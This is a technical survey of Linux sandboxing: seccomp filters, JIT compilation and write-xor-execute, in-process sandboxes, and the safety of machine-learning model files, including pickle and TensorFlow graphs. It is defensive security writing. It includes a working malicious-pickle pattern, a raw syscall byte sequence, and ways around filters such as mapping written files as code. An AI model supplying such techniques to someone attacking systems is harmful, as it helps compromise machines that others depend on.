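SysComb starts with the last state and copies the unlink call from clean-up back to listening. The program can move from listening to serving and back, so a call needed in either state must stay allowed in both, and SysComb merges their lists. It then adds the merged list to start-up. Serving now has the same list as listening, the only state that leads to it, so SysComb stops treating serving as a separate state and needs one fewer probe.

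Under the least-privilege strategy, an attacker who has taken over a thread could jump to a probe to gain the calls allowed in that probe's state. SysComb therefore accepts only transitions that it recorded during tracing. This stops jumps to unreachable states, but an attacker who can regain control after each jump might still follow the permitted transitions one by one. The attacker could then collect exactly the calls that the seccomp-like strategy allows from the start. Least privilege therefore hinders ready-made shellcode more than it hinders an attacker who knows SysComb is in use.

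### How much SysComb gained

Rossi and colleagues tested SysComb on nine servers, including Nginx, Redis and PostgreSQL, and divided each run into the four states in the example. Compared with one list for the whole run, the lists shrank on average by these amounts:

| State | Seccomp-like | Least-privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | No change | 35% |
| Listen | 12% | 48% |
| Serve | 21% | 22% |
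| Clean-up | 76% | 76% |

The two strategies are almost equal during serving, when a server handles most of its untrusted input and attacks are most likely. Letting threads gain permissions therefore adds risk for little benefit during this period.

Rossi and colleagues also examined 45 kernel flaws that attackers can exploit through particular calls. For 17 of these flaws, the serving filter protected more of the nine servers than a single filter did. The share of the 17 most common shellcode calls blocked across the servers rose from 56% to 73%. On average, the filters stopped 98 more of the 535 shellcode samples per server.

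Rossi and colleagues describe the overhead as comparable to seccomp's, which holds for some servers but not for all:

| Measurement | No filter | Seccomp | SysComb, blocking calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One getpid call | 166 ns | 217 ns | 487 ns |
| Nginx, 90th-percentile response | 7.41 ms | 7.41 ms | 8.41 ms |
| Redis, 90th-percentile response | 0.104 ms | 0.106 ms | 0.108 ms |
| Bind, 90th-percentile response | 312.8 ms | 326.2 ms | 328.4 ms |

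SysComb adds about six times as much time to a trivial call as seccomp does. Nginx responses took 13% longer with SysComb than with seccomp, while Redis and Bind slowed by 2% or less.

The lists still come from test runs. The servers' test suites covered 79% of the code on average, so SysComb may have missed calls in the rest. Rossi and colleagues checked the single lists by running the servers under them and saw no errors, but they used the same test suites that had produced the lists. Both the original runs and the check could have missed a call like the watchdog's rename.

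SysComb suits compiled programs much better than Python scripts. A user probe attaches to machine code, which in a Python process belongs to the interpreter and its libraries. To detect that a script has finished loading a model, a developer would have to find a suitable function inside the interpreter and check its arguments. FreePart instead splits a machine-learning framework's functions among separate processes.

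### The default that most containers get

Few operators work out which calls their programs need. Most containers run with the container software's default filter, which has to suit almost any program. Docker describes its own as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility" and advises against changing it. The filter is an allow list, and the version that Skarlatos and colleagues tested in 2020 permitted 358 calls, more than three times as many as SysPart allowed any of its servers. Docker's manual still gives the number of blocked calls as around 44, a figure Docker first published in 2016.

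The blocked calls are mainly ones that could affect the whole machine:

| What the default filter blocks | Docker's reason |
|---|---|
| Loading kernel modules or a replacement kernel | Containers should not change the kernel |
| Setting the clock, using the kernel's store of keys | These have no namespace, so all containers share them |
| Mounting file systems, creating most namespaces | These operations should need privileges |
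| Performance tracing with perf_event_open | It could reveal a lot about the host |
| open_by_handle_at, which opens files without a path | It once let programs break out of containers |
| Unusual settings of personality, which imitates other systems | The code is poorly tested |

Many of these calls also require a privilege that an ordinary container lacks, so the filter is a second barrier. It adds more protection for calls that don't require one, such as `personality` and those that access the key store.

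To keep ordinary software working, the default filter allows the calls that programs use to start other programs, change memory permissions and connect to the internet. An attacker who takes over a container can therefore run a shell and send out any data the container can read. The filter also allows ptrace on kernel 4.8 and later, because that version fixed the way ptrace could be used to escape a filter.

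A default filter is hard to tighten later. After Copy Fail, a flaw reachable through AF_ALG sockets, became public in April 2026, Docker released version 29.4.2, which blocked these sockets and the socketcall system call. This cut off the network for many 32-bit programs, including Windows games running under Wine and programs written in Go. Version 29.4.3 allowed socketcall again and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that can refuse an AF_ALG socket however a program requests it. On hosts that use neither AppArmor nor SELinux, an attacker can still create an AF_ALG socket through socketcall.

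Changes that break less software are easier to make. Docker 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, blocks obsolete socket families by default in both its seccomp and AppArmor profiles.

The profile that CentOS packages for Podman, an alternative to Docker, also refuses unlisted calls, but returns ENOSYS so that programs try an older call instead. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, may apply no filter. According to Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp*, a group of containers gets the default filter if its configuration specifies it or if the administrator has turned on a setting called seccompDefault. Privileged containers always run without a filter.

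## Programs that generate code while they run

Just-in-time (JIT) compilation produces machine code while a program runs, and the program then executes it. Browsers use it to speed up JavaScript, and machine-learning frameworks use it to tailor a model's calculations to a particular processor and set of tensor sizes. A static analyser cannot list the system calls this code will make, because the code does not exist when the operator writes the filter, but the filter still applies when the code runs.

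Suppose a program writes these eight bytes into memory, makes the memory executable and jumps to the first byte:

`B8 27 00 00 00 0F 05 C3`

On 64-bit x86, a program can generate eight bytes of code that call getpid. The first five bytes load 39, the system-call number for getpid, into the register rax. The next two are the instruction that enters the kernel, and the last one returns to the caller. The kernel runs the thread's seccomp filter for this call just as it would for a call from the C library, regardless of who wrote the instructions or when.

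Methods that intercept calls inside the process are much weaker against new code. Rossi and colleagues review several of them. The LD_PRELOAD setting loads a custom library ahead of all others, so the program gets that library's version of getpid. The eight bytes above don't call getpid through a library, so they bypass the replacement. The tool zpoline overwrites the system-call instructions it finds in a program with calls to a checking function, but code generated later can contain system-call instructions that it hasn't overwritten. Linux's Syscall User Dispatch can hand a process's system calls back to the process for inspection, but it exempts one region of memory, and hostile code can jump there before making its call.

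### What the allow list has to include

Generated code does weaken the filter in another way, because the operator can no longer keep the list of allowed calls short. The list has to cover every call that future code might legitimately need. One script may only read a table, while a later one may start worker processes or download a file.

evalbox, a sandbox that combines Landlock with seccomp, gives an idea of the size of such a list. The filter in evalbox's *seccomp.rs* permits about 170 calls outright, with comments explaining which ones Python, Node.js or Go needs. It permits three more (clone, socket and ioctl) after checking their arguments. Hostile code can combine these calls as freely as honest code can, for example to copy a private key to a server, so evalbox leaves decisions about files and network access to Landlock.

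Its developers removed two calls that many programs could use. The memfd_create call makes a file that exists only in memory, and execveat can start a program from an open descriptor. Together they would let a process run a program that has no place in the file tree, which the comments describe as a way around Landlock. Removing them limits which programs a process can start, but the filter still permits mmap and mprotect, so a process can add machine code to its own memory and run it.

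### Memory that is writable or executable

Write-xor-execute (W^X) is the rule that memory may be writable or executable, but not both. It hinders an attacker who can use a memory error to write bytes into a process, because those bytes cannot be executed. The attacker then has to build the attack from instructions already in the process, which is possible but takes more work.

A JIT compiler has to write code and then execute it. On Linux, it sets the memory's permissions through the third argument of mmap, which creates a memory mapping, and of mprotect, which changes one. The argument is the sum of the permissions requested, with 1 for read, 2 for write and 4 for execute. A carelessly written compiler passes 7, which breaks the rule against memory being writable and executable at the same time for as long as the mapping exists.

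*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that, on RISC-V processors, never makes the memory holding its compiled code writable and executable at the same time. Its compiler assembles the code in a buffer, calls mmap to get readable and writable memory (protection value 3), and copies the code there. It then uses mprotect to make the memory readable and executable (protection value 5) and clears the processor's instruction cache so that no stale instructions run. An attacker who can change the memory just before the switch can still run their own code. A stricter form of the rule therefore forbids making memory executable if it has ever been writable, but no ordinary JIT compiler can obey that.

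### Enforcing the rule with a filter

The protection flags are in a register, so a seccomp filter can check them. systemd, which starts the services on most Linux systems, has an option for this named MemoryDenyWriteExecute. Arch Linux's manual lists the requests that it refuses:

| Call | What a filter can check | What the option refuses |
|---|---|---|
| mmap | Protection flags | Write and execute together |
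| mprotect and pkey_mprotect | Protection flags | Any request that includes execute |
| shmat, which attaches memory shared between processes | Its flags | Execute, except on 32-bit x86 |
| memfd_create | Its flags, but not what the process will write to the file | Nothing |
| execve | Only the addresses of the path and arguments | Nothing |

The filter keeps no data between calls, so it cannot check whether memory was writable earlier, as the cover letter to *In-kernel support for memory-deny-write-execute (MDWE)* explains. It therefore has to block every mprotect request for executable memory, including some harmless ones. For example, newer Arm processors have a protection named BTI, which restricts where indirect jumps can land. To turn it on for a library, the C library called mprotect on memory that was already executable. The filter blocked the call, and services failed to start.

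Cook (2020), in *BTI interaction between seccomp filters in systemd and glibc mprotect calls*, attributed the problem to systemd's design, which relied on the details of a single call to detect a change of state. Cook wrote that enforcing the rule this way "isn't really going to work well", and thought that using a security module such as SELinux, which can follow what happens to the memory, was probably the only sane way to enforce it.

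### Enforcing it in the kernel

The kernel knows the current protection of every mapping, so it can make a finer distinction. Linux 6.3 added a check of its own, which a process turns on with prctl. Gouly and Marinas, who wrote it, describe how it differs from systemd's filter. Of the requests below, only the one to turn on BTI gets a different answer:

| Memory before the request | Request | systemd's filter | Kernel check |
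|---|---|---|---|
| None | New memory, writable and executable | Refuses | Refuses |
| Readable and executable | Make it writable too | Refuses | Refuses |
| Readable and writable | Make it executable instead of writable | Refuses | Refuses |
| Readable and executable | Turn on BTI | Refuses | Allows |
| None | Map a file as readable and executable | Allows | Allows |

systemd now prefers the kernel check where it is available. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_MDWE(2const)*, a process cannot turn the check off again. At first every child process inherited it too. After a proposal by Revest (2023), in *MDWE without inheritance*, Linux 6.6 let a process keep the check to itself. This helps a locked-down launcher that has to start a program with a JIT compiler, but a process that is meant to confine its children should not use it.

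Both mechanisms allow the request in the table's last row because Linux loads ordinary libraries that way. This is also their main gap, because a process can add new code by writing a file and then mapping it, without ever making writable memory executable. According to Arch Linux's manual, a service can get around the option if it can write to a file system that permits execution or can use memfd_create. The manual recommends hiding such file systems from the service and blocking memfd_create. Operators can also mount writable directories with noexec, which stops processes from mapping files in them as code. On GPU machines, operators may be unable to block memfd_create because CUDA needs it.

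In the 2020 discussion, Topi Miettinen suggested a kernel check that would also consider where the code came from. It would test whether anyone had modified the file, whether the process could write to the file system holding it, and whether the file came from memfd_create. The check in Linux 6.3 considers only the memory's protection.

### From a Python function to machine code

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, can compile a Python function the first time a program calls it:

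```
@torch.compile
def f(x):
    return torch.relu(x) + 1
```

Without the first line, PyTorch runs two prebuilt routines in turn. One replaces negative numbers with zero and the other adds 1, and each passes over the whole tensor. A compiler can merge them into a single loop, which saves memory traffic. On an ordinary processor, the first call goes roughly like this:

1. PyTorch reads the function's Python bytecode and records the tensor operations as a graph. It also records conditions, known as guards, under which the graph is valid, such as the type and size of x.
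2. TorchInductor, the default compiler, turns the graph into C++ source code and writes it to a cache directory, by default under /tmp.
3. It starts a C++ compiler with execve. The compiler starts further programs, such as a linker, and produces a shared library.
4. PyTorch loads the library, so the kernel maps the file as readable and executable.
5. PyTorch calls the new function. Later calls that satisfy the guards go straight to it.

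MemoryDenyWriteExecute does not stop any of this, because the process loads the new code from a file, which is the gap in the table's last row. Mounting the filesystem noexec closes the gap but makes PyTorch fail at step 4, with an error such as "failed to map segment from shared object". The filter must also permit execve and any other system calls a C++ toolchain needs, even if the process was only meant to multiply matrices.

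XLA, the compiler behind the JAX framework, generates machine code for CPUs directly in memory, using the LLVM compiler library inside its own process. It then calls mprotect to make that memory executable, which both systemd's filter and the kernel check block. XLA does not need to start a separate compiler program, so it could run under a filter that forbids execve.

For GPUs, TorchInductor usually generates code for Triton, a language and compiler for GPU programs. Triton translates each program into Nvidia's intermediate language, starts an assembler to turn that into instructions for the particular GPU, and passes them to the driver. Rules about executable memory do not affect these instructions because the CPU never executes them. Triton has usually also compiled a small C launcher for each GPU program, which the process loads as a shared library.

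| Compiler | How new code gets in | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile, main processor | A compiler program writes a library, and the process maps it | Forbidding execve, or mounting the cache directory with noexec |
| XLA, main processor | The process writes to memory and calls mprotect | MemoryDenyWriteExecute or the kernel check |
| Triton, GPU | An assembler program writes GPU code, and the driver loads it | Forbidding execve. W^X has no effect on the GPU code |

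A PyTorch program may generate machine code at run time even if it doesn't use torch.compile. PyTorch uses the oneDNN library for convolutions and some other CPU operations, and oneDNN also generates machine code as it runs.

### Compiling before the process starts

An operator can compile the model on a build machine and deploy only the result. PyTorch supports this with torch.export, which records a model's graph, and AOTInductor, which compiles the graph into a package containing a shared library. The serving process maps the library from a read-only directory. It needs no compiler and no directory that is both writable and executable.

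This approach suits a service that runs one fixed model. The operator has to choose the supported tensor sizes and the target processor in advance, and rebuild when either changes. The approach does not help a researcher who edits the model every few minutes. Libraries such as oneDNN also need testing under the rule, since they may still generate code at run time.

Browsers can avoid generating code at run time by switching off the JIT compiler and interpreting all scripts. Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft Edge's enhanced security mode do this for users at higher risk. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Firefox's score on Speedometer, a benchmark of web applications, fell by 53% without JIT compilation. A PyTorch service may slow down much less without torch.compile, because it can still run prebuilt machine-code routines. The slowdown depends on how much time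 the compiler was saving.

### Compiling first and tightening afterwards

A service can also compile while it starts and install a stricter filter before it accepts any outside input. It runs the model on sample inputs of the expected sizes, waits for all compilation to finish, and then adds a filter that forbids execve, memfd_create and every request for executable memory. FreePart similarly tightens the filters on its separate processes after first use.

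The later filter can be stricter than MemoryDenyWriteExecute. After the warm-up, the process should not need to load more libraries, so the filter can also refuse to map files as code, which closes the gap in the table. The service should install this filter with the flag that extends it to worker threads already running. The operator should also look for memory that a library left both writable and executable during the warm-up, because the new rules apply only to new requests and do not change existing memory.

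If the warm-up misses a case, the service fails later, as the watchdog did when it first called rename. By default, PyTorch compiles for the first input size it receives and compiles again when a different size arrives. A server that warmed up with batches of 8 might therefore try to start a C++ compiler when a customer sends a batch of 5. PyTorch's eager_on_recompile setting makes it use the prebuilt routines instead, so the request is slower but succeeds. A Python module that imports a compiled extension only when it first needs it can cause the same kind of failure, which the operator can prevent by importing the extension during the warm-up.

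Like entering strict mode late, this suits a service with a vulnerable framework but not a coding agent, which may run a compiler at any time. Code hidden in a model file would start running before the tightening and could prepare for it, for example by leaving more code in executable memory.

### Compiling in another process

In 2017, when Edge still had its own JavaScript engine, Microsoft separated the browser's JIT compiler from the processes that displayed web pages. As Microsoft (2017) describes, Windows stopped those processes from creating new executable memory or changing existing code, and let them load only signed libraries. The JIT compiler could not work under these rules, so the developers moved it to its own sandboxed process, which compiled the JavaScript and mapped the machine code into the page's process. The page's process could execute the code but not change it.

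Edge also stopped the page's process from starting child processes, because a child might have run under weaker rules. Microsoft noted that an attacker could still build an attack from pieces of signed code, so Edge used a separate protection that restricts indirect calls. Some graphics drivers were also incompatible with the ban on new code, so Microsoft enforced it only on computers with newer drivers, or when the CPU drew the graphics. Machine-learning workloads depend on GPU drivers even more than browsers do.

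The compiler process then becomes a target, because it has to accept requests from a page's process, which an attacker may control. Fratric (2018), of Google's Project Zero, examined Edge's version and found several flaws, which Microsoft fixed. Fratric expected other browsers to have similar problems if they moved their JIT compilers to another process.

PyTorch already runs the C++ compiler and the GPU assembler as separate programs. But if a filtered process starts them, they inherit its filter, which then has to permit everything they do. A cleaner design would start a compile service before installing the filter. The serving process would send the service a graph, and the service would put the finished library in a directory that the serving process can only read. The serving process could then do without execve, memfd_create and writable directories that permit execution.

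A service that accepts C++ source code will compile anything a hijacked process sends, so the attacker can still get the machine code that the rule was meant to withhold. Accepting only graphs of known tensor operations gives an attacker much less freedom, though the service still has to treat each graph as hostile input.

### Why the rule does not stop Python

Now suppose a process under the kernel check runs this line:

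`exec("import os; print(os.getpid())")`

Python translates the text into bytecode, a sequence of small numbers in ordinary readable and writable memory. The interpreter reads each number in turn and runs a corresponding piece of its own machine code. The kernel mapped that machine code when the interpreter started, so the process needs no new executable memory. The processor treats the new program as data, but the program still calls getpid, and it could also open files or connect to a server.

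Write-xor-execute therefore does little to stop an attacker who can supply Python code through a model file or a coding agent. Python's ctypes module can also call C functions directly, so a script is not limited to the operations in Python's standard library. The filter still checks every system call, but it cannot identify the script that caused it. The instruction pointer in the filter's record usually points into the C library, whether the call came from a trusted library or from a string of code supplied by the attacker.

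Before reading a script file, an interpreter on Linux can now use the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK to check whether the kernel would allow the file to be executed (Salaün, in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*). Salaün writes that this works well on systems that apply write-xor-execute to files, where nobody can write to a file that may run. On other systems the script could change after the check, which is another check-to-use race. The check also happens only if the interpreter requests it, and text that a program passes to exec may not come from a file, so there may be no file to check.

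Interpreters also have memory errors. Sharma and colleagues cite counts showing that 5 of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025 would have worked with the JIT compiler switched off.

### Sandboxes inside the process

JIT compilers are attractive targets because they run an attacker's program at full speed and rely on complicated reasoning to make that safe. A JavaScript compiler, for example, leaves out the required bounds check on an array index if it concludes that the index can never be too large. If that conclusion is wrong, the script can read or write memory outside the array. Ebner reports that every Chrome exploit caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays pages, and that 60% of those bugs were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A tensor compiler could make a similar mistake about index ranges, and an attacker who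 supplies the model also supplies the graph to be compiled.

Software-based fault isolation contains such mistakes without a separate process. It uses a tool that rewrites machine code so that its memory accesses and jumps stay within one region of the process's memory. Sharma and colleagues used this technique to build Mohabi, a version of Firefox that keeps its whole JavaScript engine in such a region, including the JIT compilers and all the code they generate.

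Mohabi's region is 256 GiB long and begins at a multiple of its own size. Before each write, extra instructions keep only the lowest 38 bits of the address and add the start of the region. Suppose the region starts at 0x500000000000 and hijacked code tries to write to 0x7F1234567890, which belongs to another part of the browser:

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The code asks to write here | 0x7F1234567890 |
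| Keep the lowest 38 bits | 0x001234567890 |
| Add the start of the region | 0x501234567890 |

Mohabi redirects any write aimed outside the sandbox's memory region to an address inside it, where the write may damage the JavaScript engine but not the rest of the browser. It leaves addresses already in the region unchanged. Jumps need one more restriction because x86 instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one could make the processor read a different instruction. Mohabi therefore arranges code in 32-byte blocks and forces every indirect jump to the start of a block.

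The rewriting tool also replaces each system-call instruction with a call to a trusted runtime, which permits a safe subset of calls and checks their arguments. The runtime has to check them because the extra instructions do not restrict the kernel's own memory accesses. Without these checks, sandboxed code could make the kernel write outside the region by asking it to read a file into an address there.

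### Checking generated code before it runs

Mohabi does not rely on the JIT compilers to follow these rules. It checks all code before it becomes executable, using a validator of 991 lines of C and an x86 instruction decoder. The validator found several compiler mistakes in early versions. For instance, the compilers filled unused space with zeros, and on x86 a pair of zero bytes is an instruction that writes to memory without the extra steps. The compilers also produced some unrestricted indirect jumps.

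Validation must also avoid a race, because JavaScript engines use several threads and one could change the code after the validator has checked it. A simple fix is to make the whole page of memory unwritable and check all of it after every change, but this roughly doubled Mohabi's overhead. Sharma and colleagues instead gave each code page a second address, outside the region, through which only the trusted runtime can write. To add code, the runtime makes the page read-only inside the region, writes the new code through the outside address, validates only that code and makes the page executable again. This made the added overhead negligible.

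The sandbox as a whole still has a clear cost:

| Part of the sandbox | Fall in Speedometer score |
|---|---|
| Restricting function returns | 13% |
| Restricting other indirect jumps | 6% |
| Restricting writes | 6% |
| Arranging code in blocks | 5% |
| Checking system calls | 3% |
| Everything together | 24% |
| No sandbox, but JIT compilation switched off | 53% |

The parts add up to more than the total because they affect one another. In return, the safety of the rest of the browser no longer depends on about 784,000 lines of engine code being correct.

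Under Mohabi, Firefox calls the engine through 2,250 functions and has to treat everything they return as hostile. Sharma and colleagues have written the necessary checks for only part of this interface, so a hijacked engine might still make the browser do something harmful. Mohabi also restricts writes but not reads, which is acceptable in a browser that gives each website its own process, since that process holds no other sites' secrets. A model server that handles several customers' data in one process would have to restrict reads as well, which the tool supports with slightly more overhead.

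### Partial sandboxes and proofs

Chrome already uses a lighter sandbox for V8. The talk *The V8 Sandbox* (2026) describes a shift in goal from making the compiler correct to containment while the code runs. The sandbox slows V8 by only about 1%. It encloses the JavaScript objects but trusts the JIT compilers, the garbage collector and the rest of the engine, which often read data that an attacker can change. In one bug, V8 read a function's parameter count from inside the sandbox, where an attacker could change it and make V8 misread its own stack. Sharma and colleagues count more than 150 bugs in the V8 sandbox, some caused by its gradual introduction. V8's developers plan to add a validator.

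Ebner's SafeJIT removes the errors instead of containing them. It comes with a computer-checked proof that the finished program never crashes on any input, in a precise model of the processor and of a Linux process. The proof covers all the machine code that the JIT compiler can generate. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and the proof in four weeks, producing about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. The engine is far smaller than those in browsers and supports only a subset of JavaScript, without closures or exceptions. The theorem guarantees that every system call is well formed, but not that a security policy should allow the program to make it.

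None of these systems was built for tensor compilers, but the C++ functions that torch.compile generates look well suited to them. The functions are short, mostly do arithmetic, and need almost no system calls. LLVM now includes Lightweight Fault Isolation, which isolates native code. According to LLVM's documentation, nearly all C and C++ libraries need only recompiling to run in it. The tensors would have to be in the sandbox's memory so that the compiled functions could write to them. The sandbox would not control GPU code.

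### The kernel filter behind the sandbox

An in-process sandbox can allow far fewer system calls than the process around it. Mohabi's runtime can refuse calls that the rest of Firefox uses but the JavaScript engine does not need, whereas the seccomp filter has to allow them. The runtime can also check arguments stored in memory if it first copies them out of the region so that another thread cannot change them.

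But the runtime detects a call only if the code goes through it. If the validator misread one instruction and let a raw system call through, the eight bytes from the start of this section would run without the runtime detecting them. The kernel would still check the call against the process's filter, so the attacker could make every call that Firefox needs, but no others.

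## Machine-learning frameworks and untrusted model files

A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers called weights. A file that contained only weights could not run code by itself. However, many model files also describe the Python objects or the calculation that the weights belong to, and in some formats this description is a program. Whoever wrote the file can then run code in the process that loads it, without exploiting a flaw in the framework.

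### How a pickle runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle is a list of instructions for a small stack machine inside the Python interpreter. The following 15 bytes are a complete pickle, with \n standing for a line break:

`cos\ngetpid\n(tR.`

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| c, os, getpid | GLOBAL | Imports the function os.getpid and puts it on the stack |
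| ( and t | MARK, TUPLE | Put an empty list of arguments on the stack |
| R | REDUCE | Takes both off the stack, calls the function and puts its result there |
| . | STOP | Ends the program and returns whatever is on top of the stack |

Loading these bytes calls getpid and returns the process ID as though it were the saved object. An attacker would name os.system instead and supply a shell command as its argument.

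Legitimate libraries rely on the same pickle instructions. A class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild an object. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments' values into the file, and the loader calls the function when it reads them.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that in March 2025 about 45% of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle. Researchers have found pickles on the site that steal credentials or give an attacker a remote shell.

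SafeTensors, a safer format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights. PyTorch's weights-only loader, on by default since version 2.6, still reads pickles but allows them to use only a short list of functions and classes. Some legitimate models need others. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15% contained at least one model that the loader would refuse. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, switch the loader off so that their models keep working.

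### Graphs that read and write files

TensorFlow saves a model as a computation graph, a network of operations that pass tensors to one another. Most operations do arithmetic, but the standard set also includes ReadFile and WriteFile. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301* warns that a malicious model can use WriteFile to overwrite system files without making its predictions worse. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes TensorAbuse, an attack that uses ordinary TensorFlow functions to access files and exchange data over the network.

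An attack through such a model requires neither a pickle nor a memory error. The model's operations can also run at every prediction, whereas code in a pickle starts when the file loads. An operator who confines only the loading step would therefore leave those later operations unconfined.

Even a file of saved values can be dangerous if a program uses those values without checking them. TensorFlow's security guidance gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a string in a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of a model's variables. Whoever wrote the checkpoint can then choose which file the program opens.

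### Advice from TensorFlow and Chrome

TensorFlow's developers state that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code" and tell operators to run such models in a sandbox. They see no good way to detect a malicious model, and they don't treat harm from one as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. They count a memory error in an operation as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-quality model.

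When the model is trusted, the guidance depends on the input format. It classes the libraries for PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV and a few other formats as safe for untrusted data, based on their security history. It recommends a sandbox for all other formats, including JPEG and all video.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* likewise tells users always to run untrusted models in a container, virtual machine or similar sandbox. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running language models, and its GGUF file format has no known instructions for running code. But the parser is C++ code that reads a stranger's file, so a malformed file might still exploit a memory error.

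Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* mainly concerns trusted models that receive hostile input. If Chrome can verify where a model came from, it considers the model as safe as its other code. But the software that runs the model is usually written in a memory-unsafe language, so a model that processes pictures, audio or video from a website must run in a sandbox unless another sandboxed process first converts the data to a simple format. Splitting text into tokens, the units that a language model reads, does not count as complex processing.

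Chrome's developers also assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all its output. The rest of the browser must therefore either parse the output in a sandbox or accept only simple types, such as an array of numbers. Sandboxing the model does not replace this rule, because the output has to leave the sandbox to be used.

### Checking a pickle as it loads

PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader with one that has a separate allow list for each library's models. Each list contains Python functions and classes rather than system calls. PickleBall builds it by analysing the library's source code to determine which functions and classes a benign model file could need.

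Suppose a library has a class named Model with one attribute, a Tensor. The Tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function named read_weights_to_tensor and the name of a file. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Model has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall lets the pickle import Model and puts the types of its attributes in a queue.
2. Tensor comes next. It has a `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall lets the pickle import and call read_weights_to_tensor.
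3. The function's argument is a plain string, which adds no further function to call.

If a file claims to hold a Model but names os.system, the loader refuses to call it.

The analysis cannot find everything, because Python programs may attach new attributes to an object after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces any unlisted import in a pickle with a stub, which raises an error only if the program later uses it. A model with leftover training settings can often make predictions without using the stubs.

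Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files, and compared it with three other tools:

| Tool | Method | Harmless models accepted | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Separate allow list for each kind of model | 201 | 84 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One allow list | 157 | 84 |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 236 | 75 |
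| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden behaviour | 252 | 44 |

Most of the harmless models that PickleBall refused to load were from YOLO, a family of object detectors whose files use inconsistent names for the same classes. PickleBall loaded only 19 of 63 YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis worked. Checking a pickle added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, compared with the Python version of the pickle loader. The usual C version is faster, so the difference in practice may be larger.

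The perfect score on malicious files does not show whether PickleBall would stop an attack designed to get around an allow list. None of the files was designed that way, and they used functions that no sensible list would contain. PickleBall's lists let a pickle call 61 to 64 functions, although the models from 12 of the 16 libraries called only two. PickleBall also does not restrict the arguments passed to these functions. In the example above, a malicious file could call read_weights_to_tensor with the path of the user's private key. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combined permitted functions in this way, but did not rule one out.

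### Where the loading check and the filter differ

ModelTracer raises an alarm when a model uses execve, connect, socket or chmod. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, partly because it does not flag reading or writing files. A system-call filter that blocked only those four calls would presumably have let the same 40 files run.

PickleBall and a system-call filter work at different levels, so each can stop attacks that the other allows:

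| What the model file does | PickleBall | System-call filter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls os.system to start a shell | Refuses the function | Refuses execve, if the loader can do without it |
| Uses Python's open function to read a private key | Refuses the function | Allows it, because the loader also needs openat and read |
| Calls a permitted function with the key's path | Allows it | Allows it, because the path is in memory |
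| Contains a TensorFlow graph with ReadFile | Does not check graphs | Allows it, because the framework also reads files |
| Exploits a memory error with malformed weights | Does not check weights | Limits the calls that the hijacked process can make |

Landlock blocks the three attempts to read a file, as long as its rules don't allow access to the private key. An operator who has to accept pickle files can reasonably use all three mechanisms, since PickleBall adds little delay to loading.

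Converting a pickled model to SafeTensors is often better than keeping the pickle. A disposable process with no network access, and with file access limited to the model and the output folder, can load the pickle once, save the weights as SafeTensors and exit. Any code in the pickle runs under those restrictions. It could falsify the weights, but the publisher already controlled them. This method works only if the library can rebuild the model from its own code and the weights.

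### FreePart: four processes for one framework

The main experiment on filtering inside frameworks concerns malicious input to benign software. *FreePart* (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023) begins with a program that grades scanned answer sheets. The program reads the scans with OpenCV, an image-processing library, and finds the answers at coordinates stored in a template. A student submits a crafted picture that exploits a memory error in imread, the function that decodes images. The attack changes the coordinates so that the program reads every answer B as an A.

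A filter on the whole program would not help, because the attack only changes the program's memory and needs no forbidden system call. FreePart therefore keeps the program in one process and runs the framework's functions in four others:

| Process | What its functions do | OpenCV example | Permitted system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Bring data from a file or device into memory | imread | 43 |
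| Processing | Read and write memory only | GaussianBlur | 22 |
| Visualizing | Use windows on the screen | imshow | 56 |
| Storing | Write data from memory to a file or device | imwrite | 27 |

When the grading program calls imread, FreePart forwards the request to the loading process, which decodes the image. A hijacked decoder cannot change the template, because the template is in another process. FreePart intercepts the framework calls with LD_PRELOAD, which hostile code can bypass. Bypassing it does not help an attacker here, because the exploit runs in a process that the kernel already isolates from the program.

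The division follows a pattern that Ahad and colleagues found in all 56 popular programs they examined, which loaded data, processed it, and then displayed or stored the result. A program that has finished loading usually only reads what it loaded, so FreePart makes data from the previous stage read-only when the program moves to the next one. FreePart has built-in definitions of the memory layout of common types such as OpenCV's images, but developers have to describe their own data structures.

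### How FreePart chose the system calls

FreePart first analyses the framework's code to work out where each function reads and writes data. It then runs the framework's tests and examples to find what the analysis missed, such as calls through pointers. The tests covered 80% to 92% of the functions, depending on the framework.

The same analysis determines which system calls each function needs. For a face-recognition program, for example, the loading process has three functions:

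| Function | System calls |
|---|---|
| CascadeClassifier::load, which reads a face detector from a file | openat, close, brk, fstat, read, lseek |
| VideoCapture's constructor, which opens the camera | openat, close, ioctl, mmap |
| VideoCapture::read, which fetches a picture | brk, ioctl, select |

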